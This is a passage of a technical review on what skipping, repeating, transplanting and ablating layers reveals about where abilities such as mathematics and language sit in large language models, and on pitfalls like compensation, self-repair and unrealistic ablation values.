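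The errors are also not independent, since pruned models often get stuck in loops. After s1.1-7B lost one layer, the share of its answers that repeated the same long passage at least ten times rose from 30% to 83%. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated such loops by fine-tuning, but this didn't restore the model's ability to benefit from longer reasoning. Penalising repeated words while the model wrote lowered accuracy further. With one layer removed, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME24 fell from 48% to 12% under the strongest penalty. The loops therefore seem to be a symptom of the damage rather than its main cause.

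Models can also start to loop without losing any particular block. In *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026), researchers removed individual weights instead of whole layers. With 50% to 60% of its weights removed, a 7-billion-parameter model still assigned a probability above 92% to the marker that ends the reasoning when it was given a finished piece of correct reasoning. But it tended to get stuck in loops when it had to write its own reasoning.

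Length alone doesn't determine the damage either. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), a pruned model's reasoning on GSM8K grew from 386 to 799 tokens, but its accuracy fell by only 1.9 points. If every token carried the same risk of a fatal error, the loss would have been larger. On AIME problems, the reasoning grew by 25% and accuracy fell by 14.0 points. The share of answers cut off by the token limit also rose by 13.1 points, which may explain much of the accuracy loss.

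Shrestha and colleagues' one-token sums are the best evidence that compounding errors are not the whole explanation. Removing 25% of the layers reduced average accuracy on these sums to 29% across three models, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten digits. They also tested a public version of Llama-3.1-8B with half its layers removed, which still scored well below the original after further training on about 94 billion tokens.

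This damage to single steps can then compound over a long solution. To find out whether the damage is specific to arithmetic, researchers would need a recall test that is equally short and equally difficult.

### Moving layers between fine-tuned models

Transplanting layers from one model into another is a stronger test than removing them, because general damage can't easily explain an improvement. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that could do mathematics in a second language. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics in English and another on general tasks in the second language, without any mathematics.

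First, they restored the bottom five and top two layers of the mathematics copy to their original weights. The model kept its improvement in mathematics, so the changes responsible had to be in the other 25 of its 32 layers. They then replaced the bottom three to five layers of the mathematics copy, and up to two at the top, with those from the language copy, sometimes averaging the layers next to them. Many of these arrangements worked about equally well.

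They tested the models on MGSM, a translated set of GSM8K problems. These are the average scores, with the combined models in their default arrangement:

| Language | Original model | Language copy | Mathematics copy | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8% | 24.7% | 29.5% | 32.4% |
| Telugu | 12.0% | 20.0% | 20.1% | 22.7% |
| Bengali | 29.2% | 33.5% | 38.3% | 37.1% |
| Japanese | 33.6% | 35.9% | 42.7% | 38.5% |

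The combined models beat both of the models they were made from in Swahili and Telugu, but not in Bengali or Japanese. Choosing the best arrangement for each language raised the Bengali average to 38.7%, just above the mathematics copy. The Japanese average rose to 40.1%, still below the mathematics copy. Bandarkar and colleagues suspect that their Japanese copies had learned too little to contribute much. In Swahili, the combined models did about as well as a single model trained on both kinds of data, which scored 32.1%.

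Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, applied the method to models that reason at length. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B-Base to reason in English, French, German, Spanish, Chinese or Swahili, using about 10 billion tokens for each. They then moved layers 13 to 22 from the English copy into each of the others, except the Chinese copy, where they moved only layers 13 to 20.

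The average score on tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming rose in all five languages. The French copy improved from 72.4% to 74.7%, and the Chinese copy from 70.8% to 71.6%. All five copies still reasoned in their own language. When Lasbordes and colleagues used the German or Chinese copy as the donor instead of the English one, the French copy didn't improve. The gain therefore depended on what the English copy had learned, not just on mixing two models.

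Both studies locate the changes made by fine-tuning, not the original ability. The two copies of the model start with the same weights, so exchanging a layer between them replaces only what fine-tuning changed. Both versions of the layer keep most of what it learned before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning hardly changed the bottom 16 layers of the copies that Bandarkar and colleagues trained on mathematics. Replacing the bottom five layers therefore discarded very little of that training, and the swap's success doesn't imply that a model can do mathematics without them. Nepal and colleagues found that skipping either of the first two layers of Llama-3.1-8B left it unable to write coherent text, let alone solve problems.

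### Removing mathematics without removing a block

An ability can also be separable from others without being confined to one depth. Suppose 1% of the weights in every layer are used only for mathematics. Skipping a whole layer would damage many abilities, but deleting that 1% from every layer would damage only mathematics.

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, attempted this kind of deletion with a method called MathNeuro. It gives each weight an importance score, which is the size of the weight multiplied by the strength of the signal it receives:

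importance = |W| × ‖X‖

where W is the weight and ‖X‖ measures the strength of its input over all the tokens in a text. MathNeuro adds up these scores over a sample of mathematics problems, and separately over a sample of other tasks. In each layer, it selects the weights that rank in the top few per cent for mathematics but not for the other tasks.

In Llama 3.2 1B, this method selected between 1.5% and 1.8% of the weights. Setting them to zero eliminated almost all of the model's performance on GSM8K. Accuracy on reading comprehension and MMLU fell only about as much as after deleting the same number of weights at random. The pattern held in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The deletion also ruined performance on MathQA, which is multiple-choice, so the loss can't be due only to difficulty in writing a solution.

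Increasing the selected weights by 1% or 10%, depending on the model, improved GSM8K scores by 4% to 17% without harming the other abilities. Changing the same weights could therefore improve a model's mathematical ability as well as remove it.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the selected weights were spread roughly evenly over all the layers, and Christ and colleagues conclude that models encode mathematical reasoning throughout their depth. But their method is partly responsible for this even spread, because it takes the same percentage of top-ranked weights from every layer before removing those that other tasks also need. Even if mathematical reasoning depended mostly on one layer, the method would still select candidate weights from all the others.

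The even spread shows that the weights important for mathematics overlapped with those important for other tasks to a similar degree at every depth, but not that the selected weights in each layer are equally necessary. Researchers could test this by deleting the selected weights from one block at a time. If deletion in the middle ruined the model's mathematics but deletion elsewhere had little effect, the ability would be more localised than the count suggests.

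MathNeuro shows why skipping layers can't rule out a separable ability. If the weights needed for mathematics are in the same layer as weights needed for reading, skipping that layer affects both abilities. MathNeuro separates weights within a layer, but it provides no evidence that any whole layer is selective for mathematics.

### Has anyone found a double dissociation?

Several of these studies identify layers whose loss ruins mathematics but largely spares another ability. None also finds layers in the same unmodified model whose loss does the reverse, so none shows a clean double dissociation between two blocks.

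This evidence doesn't identify layers that another ability needs but mathematics doesn't. Song and colleagues found that looking up an entry depends heavily on the early layers, but the model also can't do mathematics without them. Nepal and colleagues found no layer that was critical for recall on TriviaQA. Ng's maps for GLM-4.7 show a distinct region for arithmetic but none for emotion ratings.

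Shrestha and colleagues found that Qwen still wrote fluently without layer 23 but did much worse at mathematics. When Mistral lost layer 24, it often rambled on after giving a valid answer, but without a corresponding drop in its task scores. If both patterns had occurred in one model, they would be evidence that mathematics and orderly writing depend on different layers.

Lasbordes and colleagues came closest, by moving different ten-layer blocks from the English copy into the French one. Accuracy improved clearly only when the block included the middle layers, and the model stopped reasoning in French when the block extended beyond layer 22. Moving layers 13 to 22 therefore improved accuracy while keeping the reasoning in French. Moving later layers could change the language but did not bring the same improvement.

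This double dissociation is between changes made by fine-tuning, and it was shown for only one pair of languages. The boundary between the two regions also moves. In the Chinese copy, the researchers had to stop at layer 20 because transplanting layers 13 to 22 made about 60% of the reasoning switch to English. To test whether the original Qwen3-8B-Base has the same division, they could skip parts of the two regions separately. If it does, skipping middle layers should harm reasoning but preserve the choice of language, and skipping later layers should do the reverse.

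## What could explain the special place of the middle layers?

Lasbordes and colleagues moved layers between copies of Qwen3-8B. Moving the middle layers transferred better reasoning, and moving the later ones changed the language of the answer. Experiments that skip or repeat layers suggest a similar division in other models. Even small changes to the first or last layers usually harm the model, and most of the useful repeats are of layers in between.

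There are four main explanations. The middle layers may work in a format that all inputs share, they may refine a prediction step by step, or they may add too little to the residual stream for changes to them to matter much. The fourth is that changing the path through the layers may only bring out answers that the model had nearly reached already. More than one explanation could be true, but each makes testable predictions.

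### A shared internal format

Ng began his experiments with repetition because he guessed that middle layers reason in an internal format, while earlier layers translate into it and later layers translate out of it. Such a format should look much the same whatever language the text is in. In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng (2026) looked for these stages directly, following an experiment by a reader, Evan Maunder. Maunder had given a model the same sentence in English, Mandarin and Base64 and compared the vectors at every layer. The vectors for the three versions became nearly identical within a few layers and separated again near the end.

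Ng varied the content as well as the language. He used a sentence about photosynthesis and a line of verse about moonlight, each in English and Chinese. At every layer of the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B, he pooled each text's token vectors into one and computed the cosine similarity of every pair:

| Pair of texts | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same content, different language | 0.920 |
| Different content, same language | 0.882 |
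| Different content, different language | 0.835 |

All three figures are high because the vectors at a given layer share a large part, whatever the text. Suppose this common part has length 10, and each text adds its own part of length 1 at right angles to it. Two texts whose own parts point in opposite directions still have a similarity of 99/101, or 0.98. Ng therefore centred the vectors by subtracting the average of the four texts at each layer, then compared what was left. Removing the common part in the example changes the similarity from 0.98 to −1.

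After centring, texts in the same language were most alike up to about layer 5, and translations of the same text were most alike from about layer 10 to layer 50. Similarity across languages fell sharply from about layer 55.

In the middle region, texts in the same language also moved apart as translations moved together, and Ng concluded that the model was actively separating content from language. But centring produces this effect by itself. If four vectors of equal length add up to zero, their six pairwise cosines sum to −2, so when the two pairs of translations each reach 0.9, the other four pairs must average −0.95. With 64 texts, the average over all pairs would only have to be about −0.016, so a larger sample would largely avoid the problem. The uncentred averages don't have this flaw, and they also show translations as more similar than different texts in the same language. However,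 a scientific statement and a line of verse differ in style as well as subject.

*Positional Cognitive Specialization* (Salim, Ku and Pao, 2026) cites two other studies that found similar stages. Wendler and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to show that models such as Llama often pass through a shared representation in the middle layers before producing the target language. Tang and colleagues (2024) found that neurons specific to one language are concentrated near the two ends of the stack.

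In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that these models have a core that belongs to no single language. Many people had assumed that the models "think" in English, because their internal vectors often resemble it. The researchers identified a small set of parameters whose deactivation harms performance in every language. This supports the idea that languages share machinery, but that machinery doesn't have to be in the middle layers.

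Salim and colleagues ran a more direct test. They taught Llama 2 7B Javanese and Sundanese by training only some of its 32 layers. Training the last ten layers let the model translate single words into these languages accurately, while training the first ten brought no improvement. For translation out of these languages, training the first layers soon worked almost as well as training the whole model, and training the last layers hardly helped.

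Training four layers at each end came within 2% to 3% of full training, and training eight layers closer to the middle instead gave worse results. This is what one would expect if languages attach to the model at its two ends, and the experiment could easily have shown otherwise. Some of the effect may come from the token vectors, which the researchers trained along with the first layers, and from the unembedding matrix, which they trained along with the last. The results don't show what the middle layers do.

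Ng argues that layers working in the shared format can be repeated safely because their inputs and outputs are similar. His similarity study can't test this, because it compares different texts at the same layer, while safe repetition depends on how one text's vectors change between layers. Suppose every layer rotated all vectors by 90 degrees in the same way. The vectors of translations would remain exactly as similar as before, but a layer's output would point in a different direction from its usual input. Westerhoff and colleagues' comparison of layers in Qwen3-8B is more relevant. Blocks whose layers gave similar predictions were generally safe to repeat, but the comparison didn't cover different languages.

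Ng also reports that the region where content dominates matches the region where repetition helps "almost perfectly". His best single block, (24, 35), lies between layers 10 and 50, but this is weak evidence of a match because 31 of the 54 possible eleven-layer blocks (57%) lie there too. The harm from repeating the first and last layers is better evidence. However, Eyal and colleagues found gains from repeating attention in the very first layers of Pythia and Llama models, which is evidence against a match.

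Even a perfect match would explain only why a model still works after a second pass, not why the second pass should help. It also wouldn't show that reasoning happens in the middle layers, because translations would look just as similar if those layers only passed the meaning along.

### Gradual refinement

If the middle layers refine a prediction, a second pass through them could refine it further. The iterative inference hypothesis holds that each layer slightly improves an existing representation instead of building a new one. Rezaei Balef and colleagues trace it to research on residual networks by Greff and colleagues (2017) and Jastrzebski and colleagues (2018). They also cite evidence of self-repair, in which later layers partly correct the errors of earlier ones. Lys and colleagues based their looping method on this hypothesis, reasoning that if depth is a series of refinement steps,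 running layers again might add more steps. Treating layers as steps of a differential equation rests on a similar assumption.

However, a layer can improve a prediction the first time it runs but not the second. Suppose the right value is 10 and the current estimate is 8. A layer that closes half the gap gives 9, and a second run gives 9.5. A layer that always adds 2 gives 10, but a second run overshoots to 12.

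Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, tested whether predictions do improve gradually in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer they trained a tuned lens, which corrects the layer's vector before applying the unembedding matrix, and counted how often it ranked the model's final prediction first. The share rose from about 20% to 35% over roughly the first fifth of the layers, reached about 56% during a long middle phase, and kept rising in the last fifth.

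In deeper models, most of the additional layers are in the middle phase, which grew by 0.89 layers for each extra layer in the Qwen family and by 0.62 in OLMo2. Lombardo and colleagues conclude that deeper models use most of their extra capacity to choose between candidate tokens.

This fits gradual refinement, but the method looks for one boundary in each half of the stack, so it would divide almost any model into three phases. A trained lens can also learn by itself that one word often follows another, even if the layer it reads has made no such prediction. The researchers also acknowledge that their results are correlational, since they didn't alter the models.

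Repeating the same layer many times tests more directly whether it refines the prediction. If it does, each further run should help, but by less than the one before. Ng ran each layer of Qwen3.5-27B between two and eight times, for a total of 448 paths. The largest arithmetic gain, 0.077, came from running layer 10 three times, so running it more often brought no further benefit. The largest emotion gain was only 0.013, from running layer 27 twice, and that path lowered the arithmetic score by 0.041.

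These scores came from the 16-question probes, which are evidently too short for this purpose. Running layer 33 twice was one of the 448 paths, so it gained at most 0.013 on emotion in this test, but it gained at least seven times as much on the longer emotion test. Kapl and colleagues' results also suggest a limit to refinement, because runs beyond the second extra one often lowered scores.

The hypothesis explains less well why the middle layers are special. Siji and colleagues applied the tuned lens to the ESM2 family of protein models and found that, in the larger ones, agreement with the final prediction rose most in the last layers. If repetition continues the refinement, repeating late layers should help most, but in language models repeating them usually does harm.

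One possible explanation is that late layers make refinements that shouldn't be applied twice. Lombardo and colleagues found that updates in the last phase grew to as much as ten times their earlier length and were concentrated in fewer directions. They interpret these updates as writing the chosen token in the form the unembedding matrix needs. Running the late layers again could then overshoot, as with the layer that adds 2. Repeating them in smaller steps would test this.

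Results from training give some support to the refinement explanation, but they don't place refinement specifically in the middle. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) describes models that learn how often to run each layer, without a penalty for extra runs. Later layers came to run more often than early ones, and the increase began only after the models had become fairly good at predicting text. In the frozen Qwen3-32B, Westerhoff and colleagues found that the repeats in successful paths were spread across more of the stack on harder problems. If extra refinement happened mainly in the middle, the repeats should have stayed concentrated there.

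### A growing residual stream

Layers might also tolerate changes because each adds little to what is already in the stream. Most current language models use pre-layer normalisation, which rescales a copy of the stream to a standard size before each attention or feed-forward part. The model then adds the part's output to the original stream, which keeps growing.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that as the stream grows, later layers need larger outputs to overwrite it. If each layer adds an unrelated vector of length 1, the stream has a length of about 8 after 64 layers, so a new layer would need an output of about that length.

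The rescaling also makes layers less sensitive to one another. Suppose the stream has length 10 and neighbouring layers A and B each add a vector of length 1. Once the model rescales the stream to length 1, A's contribution changes B's input by about 0.1. If the layers' outputs change about as much as their inputs, swapping A and B changes each contribution by about 0.1, while skipping either layer removes a vector of length 1. This would explain why swapping middle layers usually does less harm than skipping them.

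*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes the weakness of deep layers to pre-layer normalisation. When the researchers removed one layer at a time from Llama 2, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models, MMLU scores barely changed for most layers beyond the 18th. By contrast, in BERT-Large, which normalises the stream itself after each addition, removing deep layers harmed reading-comprehension performance far more than removing early ones.

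BERT differs from the other models in many ways, so the researchers also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in their normalisation. These showed the same reversal on ARC Easy. But a model about twice as large scored only 40% on that test even after fine-tuning, so the small models had little accuracy to lose.

Sun, Song and colleagues then tried to correct the problem with LayerNorm Scaling, which divides the rescaled copy at layer l by √l, counting from 1. In the 130-million-parameter model, this reduced the variance of the last layer's output from as much as 175 to about 25. Removing deep layers now did more harm, and the harm from removing a layer varied less across the stack. The method also lowered the perplexity of a 1-billion-parameter model from 17.02 to 15.71. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models, because the researchers changed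 the normalisation and the role of the deep layers changed with it.

Their theory is less convincing. They argue that very deep layers would do almost nothing if the variance grew exponentially, but their own formula implies slower growth. With σ² for the variance, it gives roughly

σ²(l+1) = σ²(l) × (1 + 1/σ(l)) = σ²(l) + σ(l).

This increases σ by about half a unit per layer, so the variance grows with the square of the depth. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives slower, linear growth in the variance. In both cases, each new layer's influence shrinks gradually rather than collapsing as it would with exponential growth. Measurements in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) support the basic mechanism, since the stream's variance accumulated with depth while the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts grew only moderately.

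Later work also casts doubt on LayerNorm Scaling as a remedy. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that it concentrated computation in earlier layers rather than increasing the use of later ones. In the experiments of *LayerRoPE* (2026), models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while models with ordinary pre-layer normalisation kept improving up to 256, so their additional layers must have contributed something.

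The growth of the stream explains why the first layers matter so much, because they work on a stream that is still small. But it also suggests that the last layers should be the safest to change, and they aren't, perhaps because their updates are unusually large. Normalisation can't fully explain why layers can be reordered either, because BERT-Large also tolerated shuffled middle layers, although fine-tuning may have helped it adapt. A large stream can make repeating layers nearly harmless, but it doesn't explain why scores would rise.

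### Nudging answers that were nearly right

Small disturbances can raise a score if the right answer was already almost as likely as the wrong one the model gave. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that altered paths mostly slightly adjust answers the model has nearly reached, for example by fixing their format, and add no new reasoning. They call such models "under-elicited", meaning that a model may compute the right answer internally but fail to state it.

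Suppose a wrong answer leads the right one by 0.1 points, and altered paths shift the difference at random with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. About 31% of the paths would put the right answer ahead. If the lead were 1 point, fewer than one path in a million would do so. The same shifts can overturn right answers with narrow leads, so a fixed path raises the average score only if its shifts favour right answers. This would explain why a search with access to the answers finds so many successful paths, while a single path applied to every question usually gains little.

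The fragility of these paths also fits this explanation. Undoing a single edit often breaks a correction. On five of the six models, how often this happened hardly varied with problem difficulty, but it varied much more between models. One would expect this if fragility depends mainly on how easily a model's answers shift.

In Lys and colleagues' test on Gemma 2 2B, random noise didn't work as well as repeating a block, even though the disturbance was the same size, so the direction of the change matters. But that test used one fixed path for all questions. When paths are found separately for each question, a fair test would give random noise as many tries as the path search had and the same access to the answers.

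Nudging alone doesn't explain why the middle layers are special. But changes near the first or last layers may disturb the residual stream too much to leave a usable answer, while changes in the middle may be mild enough to alter only close decisions. In that case, a large residual stream would explain why the model still works after a change in the middle, and nudging would explain why some answers improve.

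### Comparing the explanations

"Expected" in this table means that the explanation predicts the observation in its simple form, without further assumptions.

| Observation | Shared format | Gradual refinement | Growing stream | Nudged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes at the edges do harm | Expected | Unexpected for late layers | Expected for early layers, unexpected for the last | No clear prediction |
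| Middle layers tolerate reordering | Possible | Expected if the steps are similar | Expected | No clear prediction |
| Repeating one layer has mixed results | No clear prediction | Gains should be more common | Expected, with small effects | Expected |
| Repeating some blocks raises scores | Unexplained | Expected | Unexplained | Possible, especially through format repair |
| Paths for single questions are fragile | No clear prediction | Unexpected | No clear prediction | Expected |

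Three of the explanations can account for the middle layers' tolerance of reordering, so it is the least useful observation for choosing between them. The harm from altering the outer layers is more informative if the two ends are considered separately. Harm from altering the first layers fits a shared format and a growing stream equally well, but harm from altering the last layers favours the shared format.

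A shared format and a growing residual stream could explain why repeating a block does little harm, but not why it can improve the model. The improvement could come from refinement or nudging. Mixed results from repeating single layers don't settle which, because some layers may refine the prediction and others may not. Those results can also be explained without Ng's indivisible circuits.

The paths' fragility is better explained by nudging than by refinement, but these paths come from searches that kept whichever path produced the right answer. A fixed block that improves a whole benchmark could work differently. Researchers could choose a block on one set of questions and test it on new multiple-choice questions, with the options in several orders. If the block refines the model's reasoning, it should correct some answers that were far from right, and those corrections should survive the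 reordering. If it only nudges close decisions, the gains should come mainly from questions where the right option was already a close second, and many should disappear when the options are reordered.

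## How can these experiments mislead?

When Nepal and colleagues skipped layer 23 of Qwen-2.5-7B, the model lost most of its ability to do mathematics, while skipping many other layers did little harm. Skipping a layer can be harmless because other parts of the model make up for it, so those other layers may still contribute to mathematics. It can also be harmful because later layers receive an input they can't use, so the loss doesn't show that layer 23 does the mathematics. Even if mathematics does require a layer, that layer may have a much more general function.

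### Compensation

Suppose the right answer to a question is 7. Layer A writes 7 into an empty entry of the residual stream. A later layer, B, writes 7 there only if the entry is still empty. Layer C writes to an entry that no other layer reads.

| Layers skipped | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| A | 7 |
| B | 7 |
| C | 7 |
| A and C | 7 |
| A and B | 0 |

If layers A and B can each supply the answer and layer C contributes nothing, skipping any one of the three doesn't hurt performance. Single skips therefore can't distinguish A and B from C. Skipping B hurts performance only when A is skipped too.

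McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a 32-layer version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model. They gave it 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured the importance of each layer's attention part in two ways. The first was its direct effect, or how much its output raises the score of the model's top answer when multiplied by the unembedding matrix. The second was how much that score fell when they replaced the output with one from a different prompt. The second number should be at least as large as the first, because the replacement also removes the original output from the input to later layers, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

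The later layers had changed their behaviour in two ways. In one example, replacing the attention output of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Some late feed-forward parts, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. For the middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost score. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have encouraged such backups.

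Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect on that score. If a head directly contributes 0.5 and replacing its output removes that contribution but lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in the later layers of many models, but it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's lost contribution, so the correct token scored higher without the head.

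Some of this repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from any backup. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector, and the normalisation then enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling alone makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect.

Another part of the apparent repair arises because removing a head also removes the later responses that counteract it. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right answer's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. That looks like 70% repair, although no other component has replaced the head's contribution.

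Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of release explains self-repair in general. They had four models judge whether statements were true, and gradually weakened and then reversed the signal from the one or two neurons that mattered most. Of 81 later components, 68 responded in proportion to the change, whereas a backup that switches on when needed should do nothing until the signal is weak enough. Of those 68, 52 pushed against the signal. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B opposed the correct verdict in the intact model, with a contribution of −2.1, which rose to +3.9 as they reversed the signal and then exaggerated the reversal. However, they tested only one task, with a one-word answer, and only components whose weights favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

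The clearest candidate for a true backup is in GPT-2 small. Three attention heads help the model complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers Mary's lead over John by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Ahmad and colleagues dispute that such heads are dormant. Seven of the ten heads their method could reach in this circuit responded in proportion to the signal, and all seven were already opposing it.

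The two mechanisms may operate together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text in Pythia-410M, one after another. As it did, backup heads contributed more and more, and the heads that normally suppress the answer suppressed it less, until almost no suppression remained.

Whichever account is right, removing one part at a time can understate what each part does. To address this, Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the suspected main heads, and look for heads whose effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.94 at identifying the eight known backup heads, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the score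 fell to 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

Skipping layers in pairs can reveal overlap that skipping them one at a time misses. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) studied the feed-forward parts of GPT-2 small on a task that requires the model to choose a later year. Removing the one in layer 1 lowered the right answers' lead by 0.374, and removing the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, more than the two separate drops combined (0.891), which suggests that their functions overlap. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) found the same pattern for groups of nearby layers in several larger models. In Qwen3-1.7B, the sum of the separate losses fell short of the joint loss by 21% with two groups removed and by 50% with six.

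Removing several layers together can also do less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. In the mixture-of-experts model tested in *Accordion* (2026), removing layers 13 to 15 together did only 15% of that sum, while removing layers 7, 11 and 15 together did almost exactly the sum. One possible reason is that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's updates. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found this in five of the seven model families it examined, where the updates of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If layer 14 mostly cancels an error added by layer 13, removing only one of them leaves either the error or a needless correction, so removing both may do less damage.

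*Accordion* warns that such ratios alone don't establish compensation, and researchers must also measure how the remaining layers respond. Rezaei Balef and colleagues did this in models for tabular data by extracting a prediction after every layer. Performance often dropped right after an altered layer and recovered in later layers. But in TabPFN 2.5, performance typically never recovered from changes to early layers.

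### Unfamiliar inputs

Skipping a layer sets its contribution to zero, which may never happen in normal use. Suppose a layer adds 11 to some entry of the stream if a statement is true and 9 if it is false. Later layers use the difference, but training has also adapted them to an entry near 10. Three ways of removing the layer's information have different effects:

| Replacement | True statement (normally 11) | False statement (normally 9) |
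|---|---|---|
| Zero (a skip) | 0 | 0 |
| The layer's average output | 10 | 10 |
| Its output on another statement | 9 or 11 | 9 or 11 |

Ahmad and colleagues propose a scale for comparing such replacements:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the value inserted, m is the midpoint between the two normal values, and Δ is the opposite case's normal value minus this case's. A λ of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the opposite signal. Inserting the average gives 0 in both cases. Skipping gives 2 × 10 / (−2) = −10 for a true statement and 2 × 10 / 2 = +10 for a false one. So skipping makes the signal ten times as strong instead of removing it, and also reverses it for true statements. A model altered in this way might call every statement false, and a researcher could mistake that for the loss of an ability to judge truth.

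The average is the mildest replacement in this example, but no statement produces a 10. An average output over thousands of varied inputs may not resemble the output for any of them. An output from another input is realistic, but it may contradict the rest of the stream, and it adds a wrong signal as well as removing the right one. The result also depends on which input is used, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 inputs for each prompt.

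Rushing and Nanda recommend against replacing outputs with zeros, which changes the length of the residual stream more than other replacements do. They tested one attention head of Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. Setting its output to zero shortened the stream on all of these tokens, while inserting its outputs from other text shortened it on 91%. Zeroing another head, in the last attention layer, sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head's output had been adding to that score.

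These results concern heads and neurons, but the same comparison would help interpret the effects of skipping a whole layer. If Qwen could still do mathematics with layer 23's output replaced by its average, the later layers would have needed only the layer's constant contribution, not anything it calculated about the problem. If Qwen still failed at mathematics but kept its other abilities, disruption would be a less plausible explanation for the failure.

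Fine-tuning the model after skipping a layer can also reduce the mismatch. If performance on a task is still impaired after fine-tuning, as Shrestha and colleagues found for arithmetic, that is stronger evidence that the task depends on the skipped layer than a drop measured immediately after the skip. A recovery is harder to interpret, because the remaining layers may have adjusted to their new inputs or learned to perform the skipped layer's function.

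Repeating a block can cause the same kind of disruption. The matching control is to add random noise of the same size, which Lys and colleagues tried on Gemma.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Even without compensation or disruption, a part could be necessary for a task without performing it. Jonas and Kording (2017) demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using a system whose workings engineers know completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor family used in the Apple I and the Atari games console. They disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

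Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude, as a neuroscientist might from a similar result in a brain, that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong is specific to that game. The transistors belong to simple circuits, such as ones that add binary digits, and one game happened to need a circuit that the others could start without.

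Double dissociation doesn't solve this problem. If one transistor were needed only for Donkey Kong and another only for Space Invaders, they would form a perfect double dissociation, even though neither had anything to do with the content of its game. The result would hold for the three games tested but probably wouldn't predict which transistors a fourth game needs.

Jonas and Kording reply that the behaviours were too complicated. They suggest they could have learned more from disabling transistors if the processor had performed the same mathematical operation at every step. Shrestha and colleagues' sums with one-token answers are closer to that than GSM8K's word problems. It also helps to test other tasks that may share the operation, such as the computer code that went wrong when Qwen lost layer 23.

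A layer is also much larger than a transistor, with millions of weights, so it could plausibly contain a whole operation. Jonas and Kording accept that removing a large component, such as the console's graphics chip, might roughly separate functions, but they deny that knowing where a function is amounts to understanding how it works.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Research on factual recall gives a reason to doubt that changing the part of a model where an ability is located is the best way to control it.

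Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a model recalls a fact, using a method called causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save every internal vector.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model usually loses the answer.
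3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer.

The effect of that vector is

P(Seattle, restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted).

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Feed-forward parts accounted for most of the effect at that token, peaking at 6.6 points compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

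They then tried to change facts there, with a method called ROME. It treats one feed-forward weight matrix W as a lookup table, in which an input k that represents the Space Needle retrieves an output Wk. To make k retrieve a new output v, such as one that leads to "Paris", ROME sets

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

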